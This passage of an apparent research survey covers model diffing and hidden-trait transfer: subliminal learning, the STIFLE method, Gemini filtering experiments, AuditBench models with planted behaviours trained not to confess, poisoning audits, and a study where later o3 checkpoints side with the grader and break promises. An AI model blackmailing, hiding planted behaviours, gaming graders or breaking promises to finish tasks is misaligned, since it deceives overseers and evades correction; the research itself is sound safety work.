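The argument also holds only near the shared starting point. Zhang and Chen trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained students on random noise to match six extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The students learned to recognise digits almost as well as their teachers. But as the teachers moved farther from the starting weights, transfer rose at first and then fell. In a harder test, the teacher had learned to confuse trousers with sandals, and the student was trained to match only the teacher's outputs for digits. A small fully connected network passed on about 41% of the confusion, but convolutional networks passed on almost none, so a positive overlap can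 be too small to matter.

A system prompt telling the teacher to love cats doesn't change its weights, so the theorem does not directly explain the original experiment. Blank and colleagues propose that the prompt shifts the teacher's activations by a nearly constant vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's numbers. Almost nothing transferred when they removed this vector from the teacher as it wrote the numbers, but the preference did transfer when they added the vector to a model without the cat prompt. Preferences that steering couldn't produce, such as those for raccoons and frogs, did not transfer.

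### How much the shared weights matter

In the original study, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the effect of smaller differences between models, using small Pythia models that differ in their initial weights, the order of their pretraining data, or both. It measured how much training on the teacher's numbers raised the student's probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal.

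| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared initial weights, but it is far stronger with them. The medians exclude runs that did not beat the controls, so the real gap is wider than 35.3 against 0.8. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability. The gap was smaller in a second family of models, OLMo, at 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when both the initial weights and the pretraining data differed.

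The signal in the numbers can be quite simple. Tang and colleagues replaced each number in the training lists with one drawn at random, keeping only how often the teacher started a list with each number. In Pythia, 40% to 92% of the transfer survived, compared with only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so more of OLMo's signal probably depends on the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) finds that trait transfer also weakens or disappears when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing. The title is too strong, because Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA.

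### Marks of the trait and marks of the teacher

Some of what a student inherits may come from the trait itself, and some from the particular teacher. In *A balloon effect* (November 2026), Kim and Choi separated the two by training a second teacher for each trait from a different random seed. They used 16 traits, half of them preferences for rare animals and half emotions. The teachers wrote in six formats that contain no ordinary words, such as three-digit numbers, punctuation marks and DNA-like strings. This gave 96 combinations of trait and format for each of two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

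To expose hidden traces, Kim and Choi banned each format's own symbols, such as every digit. The teachers often wrote the trait's name instead. Kim and Choi excluded the names and their fragments, then compared the rest of the unusual output item by item. The agreement between two teachers of the same trait was mostly below 20% of the agreement between two halves of one teacher's output. By this measure, most of the visible trace was specific to the individual teacher.

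The activations had more in common. For each fine-tuned teacher, Kim and Choi calculated the average difference between its activations and a neutral teacher's, then subtracted the average difference across all eight traits in the group. They used the resulting vector to predict which items a teacher would overproduce, and checked whether the prediction fitted the right trait better than the other seven. By chance, the right trait would fit best in 12 of the 96 combinations.

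| Source of the vector | Right trait ranked first, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| The same teacher | 55–65 |
| The teacher from the other seed | 28–42 |
| Chance | 12 |

After subtracting chance, the second teacher's vector did between 30% and 70% as well as the teacher's own. These percentages compare counts of correct matches, so they don't mean that the trait makes up half of the activation difference.

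Even the part of the difference that two seeds share may not be the trait, because both teachers learned from the same kind of answers. Fine-tuning the animal teachers mostly promoted the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "ch" for the chub (a fish). It promoted the name about equally whether teachers were trained to like, dislike or merely mention the animal, so most of this difference is not a preference. By contrast, teachers told in a system prompt to love large, fast animals tended to write larger numbers. These prompted teachers had no training seed to vary, so Kim and Choi reworded the prompt instead. In Qwen, the new wording reproduced the pattern at 44% to 93% of the maximum that the split halves allowed.

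They also tested whether visible features of the numbers predict what a student learns, using teachers told to love ravens or snails. The raven teachers' numbers had larger first digits on average. Resampling the answers to remove this difference left 104% of the transfer. Banning 14 features, such as a particular digit in a particular place, left only 26%, although the two teachers' character frequencies still differed 81% as much as before. These percentages are uncertain because the original transfer was small, changing the odds between the two names by less than 2%.

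In one test, Kim and Choi fixed every number in advance, so the teachers could vary only the spacing, the commas and the length of the list. More than 90% of the two teachers' answers were identical. The students still differed, but in the wrong direction: the raven teacher's students leaned towards snails. The two-weight example shows how a student can move towards its teacher's outputs and away from the teacher's trait, although nobody has shown that this happened here.

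### Looking for an unknown trait across several datasets

Egan and colleagues developed a method for finding an inherited trait without knowing what it is. In STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), from October 2026, researchers fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher. Each dataset $j$ gives a weight update $\Delta_j$. For any direction $v$ of length 1, the number $c_j(v) = \Delta_j\cdot v$ is how far dataset $j$ moved the model along $v$. The inconsistency of the direction is

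$$\rho(v) = \frac{\text{variance of } c_j(v)}{\big(\text{mean of } c_j(v)\big)^2}$$

A trait that the teacher brings to everything it writes should move every update by about the same amount, which makes $\rho$ small. A skill should have a larger $\rho$, because some datasets exercise it more than others. STIFLE estimates the trait direction as

$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average update and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the updates. If the directions are uncorrelated, this divides the mean along each one by its variance.

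Suppose the updates move the model by 1 on average along the trait, with a variance of 0.01, and by 4 along a skill, with a variance of 4. The average update is (1, 4), and the trait accounts for 6% of its squared length. Dividing each component by its variance gives (100, 1), which is almost entirely the trait.

Egan and colleagues prove that the share of $\hat u$ that points away from the trait is at most

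$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2$$

plus a small error, where $\rho_{\text{skill}}$ is the lowest inconsistency of any shared skill. In the example, the bound is $(0.01/0.25)^2$, or 0.16%. The proof needs four conditions:

- Every dataset pushes the model the same way along the trait, and much more evenly than along any shared skill.
- The strength of the trait does not rise or fall with the strength of any skill across the datasets.
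- The datasets are varied enough for the parts specific to each task to cancel in the average.
- The shared skills make up at least as much of the average update as the trait does.

A consistent writing style could meet all four. If a teacher writes short sentences and polite endings in every dataset, these habits will be in every update, and STIFLE cannot distinguish them from a love of owls. If the teacher has both, the estimate may blend them. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the method always returns some direction, which may not be a trait. They recommend amplifying the direction and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

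Low variance across the datasets used to find a direction is not evidence that the direction is meaningful. Even updates with nothing in common can extend equally far along some direction, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) do along (1, 1). With nine updates in a space of about 20 million dimensions, such a direction will almost always exist, whether or not the teacher has a trait.

Egan and colleagues avoid this problem by computing each direction from nine tasks and removing it from the update for a tenth task that wasn't used to compute it. For the animals and tasks they tested, some strength of removal eliminated the preference with little or no loss in task performance. When they subtracted five to eight times the original component, the model mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which would reveal the trait to someone who didn't know about it.

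At that strength, however, the model also mentioned the animal when asked which one it disliked. Subtracting a preference several times should produce an aversion, so the direction may represent the animal more than a liking for it. Edits this large also ruin task performance, which makes their effects hard to interpret. The test also favoured the method. Each teacher generated all its datasets under a single system prompt that instructed it to "imbue" its answers with love for the animal, so the trait was probably about as consistent as a trait can be.

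### Switching the teacher in Gemini's training

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied inherited traits in a more realistic setting. The lab's earlier *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. Filtering bad examples out of the fine-tuning data nevertheless often had surprisingly little effect. In June 2026, the lab's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigated why by comparing the training of Gemini 3 Flash with that of Olmo 3.

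The team measured three traits: doubting that the year is 2026, blackmailing someone in a highly contrived test, and expressing negative emotion when a user keeps saying that an answer is wrong. They took 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only which model wrote the answers. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 or from the two other models that wrote Olmo's original training answers. Negative emotion fell whenever the team used Olmo's prompts, and which model wrote the answers made little difference.

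They then changed the answers to small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two available answers mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's on the date prompts removed date confusion, and doing the same on the roleplay prompts removed blackmail. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect. The trait also appeared when only the small group had Gemini's answers and all the other prompts had Olmo's.

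Dropping the date prompts leaves the model to infer how to treat dates from the rest of Gemini's answers. Switching them also adds hundreds of examples of a different behavior, so the success of switching doesn't show that the trait was located in those 734 answers.

Google DeepMind lists seven explanations for why filtering fails:

- The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalises from them.
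- The trait passes through subliminal learning.
- The data teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts the Gemini character that it learned about in pretraining.
- The model infers from the remaining answers what kind of assistant would write them, and that assistant has the trait.
- The prompts don't specify how to behave in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining.
- Certain prompts cause the trait, whoever answers them.
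- Pretraining has fixed the trait, and no fine-tuning data would remove it.

The last three cannot be the main cause of date confusion or blackmail, because changing only the answers changed both traits. The team also sees evidence against a single "Gemini" character, since the three traits responded differently to the same changes.

The team argues against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' results weaken that argument, since they show that some transfer can happen between models with different starting weights. But such transfer was usually weak, and the traits here depended on answers with relevant visible content. It is therefore more likely that the filter missed mild examples, or that the trained model inferred what kind of assistant wrote the answers. The team could not tell which explanation was right.

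Blackmail is the harder of the two traits to interpret. Olmo itself almost never identified the opportunity for blackmail, so its lack of blackmail may reflect limited ability. Nearly every change to the data also affected blackmail, including Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from a safety dataset. Google DeepMind suggests that the student inherits a tendency to roleplay, which leads to blackmail in a test that resembles a story.

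## Controls that separate a trait from its confounds

To separate a trait from other properties of the data, effects of the training procedure, and errors of the tool, researchers have to make further comparisons, each of which changes one of these and holds the others fixed. The steps below start with choices made before training and end with tests of the resulting difference.

| Step | Removes | Leaves |
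|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tune a second copy on matched data without the trait, and subtract it instead of the base model | Effects of the procedure, and whatever the two datasets share | Everything else that differs between the datasets |
| 2. Balance length and topic across the two datasets | Those two confounds | Confounds that nobody thought to balance |
| 3. Repeat both runs with new random seeds | Chance differences between runs | Whatever the data teaches every time |
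| 4. Repeat with data from a second source | Habits of the first source | Habits common to both sources |
| 5. Subtract a different reference model | Peculiarities of one reference model | Confounds in the fine-tuned model itself |
| 6. Test the difference on new formats | Ties to one layout or answer label | Confounds that accompany the trait in every format |
| 7. Add the difference to a model, and remove it | Differences with no effect on behaviour | Confounds that have effects of their own |

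The matched fine-tune is probably the most valuable of these controls. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) looks for tasks on which poisoned training data has changed a model's answers. When the auditor compared the suspect model with its base model, a score that used only next-token probabilities found more poisoned tasks than two signals from the models' internals. The internal signals ranked every poisoned task in the top three only when the auditor compared the suspect model with clean fine-tuned models. An outside auditor rarely has such models, but a developer can train them.

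Szablewski and colleagues tried several of the other steps on their model organisms. For step 5, they compared each organism with its last checkpoint before preference training, and then with a model that had gone through the same preference training without the quirk. The choice of comparison model often made little difference to the results from activation oracles and steering, but the logit lens results differed widely. For step 3, they retrained the organisms that had false beliefs about cakes, using the same data in two new orders, and the scores barely changed. However, that quirk was hard to find in every version, so the scores had little room to vary. Other differences may not be as stable, since Kim and Choi's second-seed teachers shared little of their visible traces.

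Changing the source of the training data made more difference than changing its order. Szablewski and colleagues trained models to mention submarines in military contexts, using either existing answers they had adapted or fully synthetic ones. The models showed this quirk about equally often, but it was generally harder to find in those trained on synthetic answers. So some of what the tools detected came from the dataset rather than the quirk.

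Researchers who can't train new models can partly replace steps 2 and 6 with existing methods. The covariance projection of Xenos and colleagues can remove some topics from an existing vector, and Yuan and Vlachos's cross-rule transfer test can reveal a bias toward an answer label.

### A design with four models

A developer can combine the first two steps by fine-tuning four copies of one base model on answers to the same prompts. The answers are kind or neutral, and long or short. Suppose that the average activations change by these amounts, with kindness first and length second:

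| | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kind answers | (3, 4) | (2.9, −0.3) |
| Neutral answers | (0.2, 3.9) | (0.1, −0.2) |

With only the kind-long model, the developer would again get (3, 4), the "kindness vector" that is mostly length. Subtracting the neutral model from the kind one at each length gives

$$(3, 4) - (0.2, 3.9) = (2.8, 0.1), \qquad (2.9, -0.3) - (0.1, -0.2) = (2.8, -0.1)$$

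and the average of the two is (2.8, 0), which contains no length.

The neutral-long model also lets us measure how much of the kindness came from fine-tuning on polished answers of any kind, which we couldn't tell from the single difference. Here it was 0.2 of the 3 units. If such fine-tuning had added 2 units, the neutral-long model would have been near (2, 4), and the kindness difference for long answers would have been only about 1.

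The average can still mislead if kindness and length interact, meaning that the effect of kind answers depends on their length. If the two differences had been (2.8, 2) and (2.8, −2), their average would also be (2.8, 0). It would show no change in length, even though kind answers had made the long-answer model wordier and the short-answer model terser. If the differences had been (2.8, 0) and (0.4, 0), because a short answer has little room for sympathy, the average of (1.6, 0) would match neither pair. The developer should therefore look at both differences before averaging them. In the table, they differ by (0, 0.2), so the interaction is small.

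Interactions are also harder to measure than averages. If chance adds an independent error with standard deviation $s$ to each model's result, the average of the two differences has an error of $s$, but the gap between them has an error of $2s$, so measuring the interaction equally well takes four times as many runs. With $s = 0.1$, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.2.

The design also balances only the properties the developer thought of. If the kind answers contain more exclamation marks at both lengths, the resulting vector will include a tendency to use exclamation marks. Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of models, so five properties require 32 models, not counting repeats with new seeds. Developers can train fewer if they assume that some interactions between properties are negligible.

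### Why adding the vector is not enough

A causal test that scores only kindness would give the mixed vector (3, 4) a slightly higher score than the clean vector (2.8, 0), because the mixed one adds more kindness. The test also has to measure length, and preferably other properties the developer didn't plan to change.

Removing the vector can be more informative, provided that the test includes answers in which the trait and the confound come apart. Take a short, kind answer at (3, 0). Removing the part of it along (3, 4) leaves

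$$(3, 0) - \frac{9}{25}(3, 4) = (1.92, -1.44)$$

Removing the mixed vector leaves the answer with 64% of its kindness and makes it shorter, which removing a kindness vector should not do. Removing the part along (2.8, 0) takes away all the kindness without changing the length. On long, kind answers at (3, 4), removing the mixed vector would take away all the kindness, so the mistake would stay hidden.

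The same four models can be used for another check. Subtracting the short models from the long ones, instead of the neutral ones from the kind ones, gives an average length vector of (0.1, 4.2). Adding this vector should change the length of the answers and almost nothing else. If it also made the answers much kinder, the two traits would be entangled in the model's behaviour even though their vectors were nearly perpendicular.

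### Tests with a planted answer

To test a diffing tool in general, researchers can use models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 such models, built from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours such as flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator could chat with each model and use one additional tool. The investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses described the behaviour.

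| Investigator's tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |

The three best tools all question the model using many different prompts written by a second language model. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat. Tools that read or change activations helped with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confessing. Average success on these models rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, these tools did 3 to 4 points worse than chat.

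The honesty vector is the difference between activations for honest and dishonest answers. Steering with it did harm because models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads. The vector may include a tendency to confess regardless of whether the model is misaligned. If every model in a test were misaligned, that tendency would be easy to mistake for honesty.

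None of the 13 tool setups in *AuditBench* subtracts a base model, so these scores don't measure model diffing directly. On narrower organisms, investigators with the Activation Difference Lens did far better than those who could only chat with the model. *Diff Mining* found tokens related to about a third of the biases planted in another set of models, without probing for particular biases. In the tests by Szablewski and colleagues, tools also generally did better when they had a reference model to subtract.

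Better questioning reduces diffing's advantage, however. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model that describes behavioural differences between two models did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and tended to find more abstract differences. Diffing thus has a clear advantage over plain chat when the training was narrow, but no proven advantage over a well-designed set of questions. The method in *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, reached 59% on the AuditBench models, compared with 44% for the best tool that works on a model's internals.

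A diffing tool can also succeed by detecting traces of how researchers planted the behaviour. *Diff Mining* sorted the changed tokens of one model organism into clusters. Two clusters matched the planted topics, cakes and computer code, but a third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest direction of each weight difference and reports that the behavioural changes are concentrated there. The AuditBench models were all trained with LoRA, which tends to concentrate weight changes in a few directions regardless of the data. Some of that concentration may therefore come from LoRA, and researchers could test this with a fully fine-tuned organism.

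Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. *Diff Mining* describes an earlier auditing game that included clean models. Two of the game's five models deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three were harmless decoys, and the human auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The diffing agents in *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* have to report that they found no difference if their hypotheses don't survive checking. Running such agents on pairs of models that differ only in their random seed would test whether they do so.

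### Tracing a change to training pairs

Before-and-after comparison works back from a change in the model to its cause, whereas *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) starts with the training data. The researchers, at Goodfire, predicted what a set of preference pairs would teach a model, trained the model, and then altered the training to see whether the effects went away. They used Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs used to train OLMo 3. Ai2, which develops OLMo, explained in September 2026 that its published data, checkpoints and training recipes let Goodfire change one part of the process and measure the result.

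The prediction is itself a subtraction. A sparse autoencoder measures how much more often each group of related concepts appears in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Preferred answers tend to be longer, so many concepts appear in them more often for that reason alone. The team therefore compared the pairs in a cluster $B$ of similar pairs with all the others:

$$\Delta = \text{average difference inside } B - \text{average difference outside } B$$

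If length gives a concept an advantage of 0.10 across the dataset, and the concept's advantage in one cluster is 0.35, $\Delta$ is the difference, 0.25. Subtracting the dataset-wide advantage removes a length effect that is the same in every cluster, but not one that is stronger in some clusters. The team also kept only effects with the same sign in both halves of the data.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how concepts changed across the dataset and 58% of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Both the predictions and the measurements used Dolci prompts and the same autoencoder, so the fit may be worse on other prompts.

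Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that training made models more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction, a change researchers already knew to test for. The team traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer went along with the story and the rejected one refused. They also used the method to find changes that few researchers would think to test for. One example came from a cluster of requests for stories in which someone passes gas in a pond and kills the fish. The preferred answers contained the story, and the trained model wrote such stories enthusiastically.

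To test fixes, Bhalla and colleagues removed examples, steered the model during training, or subtracted a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction. In models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, correcting the reward restored refusals of harmful requests more consistently than other fixes did, and it kept much of the gain in general ability. Training had also taught the model to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions and to invent links on sensitive topics. The best corrections reduced both on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

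These corrections rely on the additivity assumption again, this time that concepts contribute independently to the reward. The team tested this by targeting one kind of formatting at a time, such as bold type or emoji. Most of the corrections also reduced other kinds of formatting, so a "bold type" direction was often a direction for decorated text in general. Corrections based on autoencoder latents were more specific but also weaker.

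*Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* reports a less encouraging retraining test. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, scored each example for its contribution to various behaviours, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained. Because any removal changes the model somewhat, they compared this with removing the same kind of data at random. Targeted removal did little better than random, except for refusal, even though some of their scores were variants of Goodfire's. They studied supervised fine-tuning and Goodfire studied preference pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement. But refusal is also where Goodfire's fixes worked best, and in its earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire reduced harmful compliance by removing examples. The evidence that researchers can trace a behaviour to particular examples is good for refusal but weak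 for most other traits.

### Teaching opposite beliefs

Some traits are hard to isolate because they normally produce the same behaviour as something else. A model may be honest because its developers want honesty, or because it predicts that honest answers will get high scores from the automated grader used in reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards honesty, researchers can't distinguish these two reasons by comparing checkpoints.

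Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents such as news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

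$$R(\text{grader: single, users: double}) - R(\text{grader: double, users: single})$$

where $R$ is how often the model uses single quotation marks. A positive result means that it sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

Early tests with documents about only one party failed. Models that learned what one party wanted generalized it to the others, so their behaviour changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. Using documents in which the two parties want conflicting things removes this confound.

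The team applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They used three features of coding style and all six pairs of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training. Preferences in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any document.

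In a further test, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed in the documents over whether to complete a task or be honest. The model then had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

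This design also has four models, but here the interaction is the result of interest. The effect of the belief grew by 62 percentage points between the two checkpoints. It also grew in log-odds, from about 0.7 to 4.2, so the growth isn't an artefact of using percentages, which compress changes near 0% and 100%.

Højmark and colleagues also ran tests with a known answer. They trained three organisms to please the grader, OpenAI's leadership or users, and the method identified the first two on all four sets of tasks. The organism trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four. The team attributes this to the organism, because the original model already favoured the grader and the new preference was the weakest of the three. That is plausible, but the method has still not been shown to recognise a user-pleasing model reliably. The method did better on a model that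 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The method's fine-tuning can introduce confounds of its own. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise much less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The team didn't check broadly for other side effects on unrelated prompts. Differences in how believable the documents are could also bias any single gap, but they can't easily explain why the gap grew, since every checkpoint was trained on the same documents. The gap could also have grown because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or recalled them more often while reasoning. The team found that neither explanation accounted for the growth, although all the evidence of growth comes from one training run.
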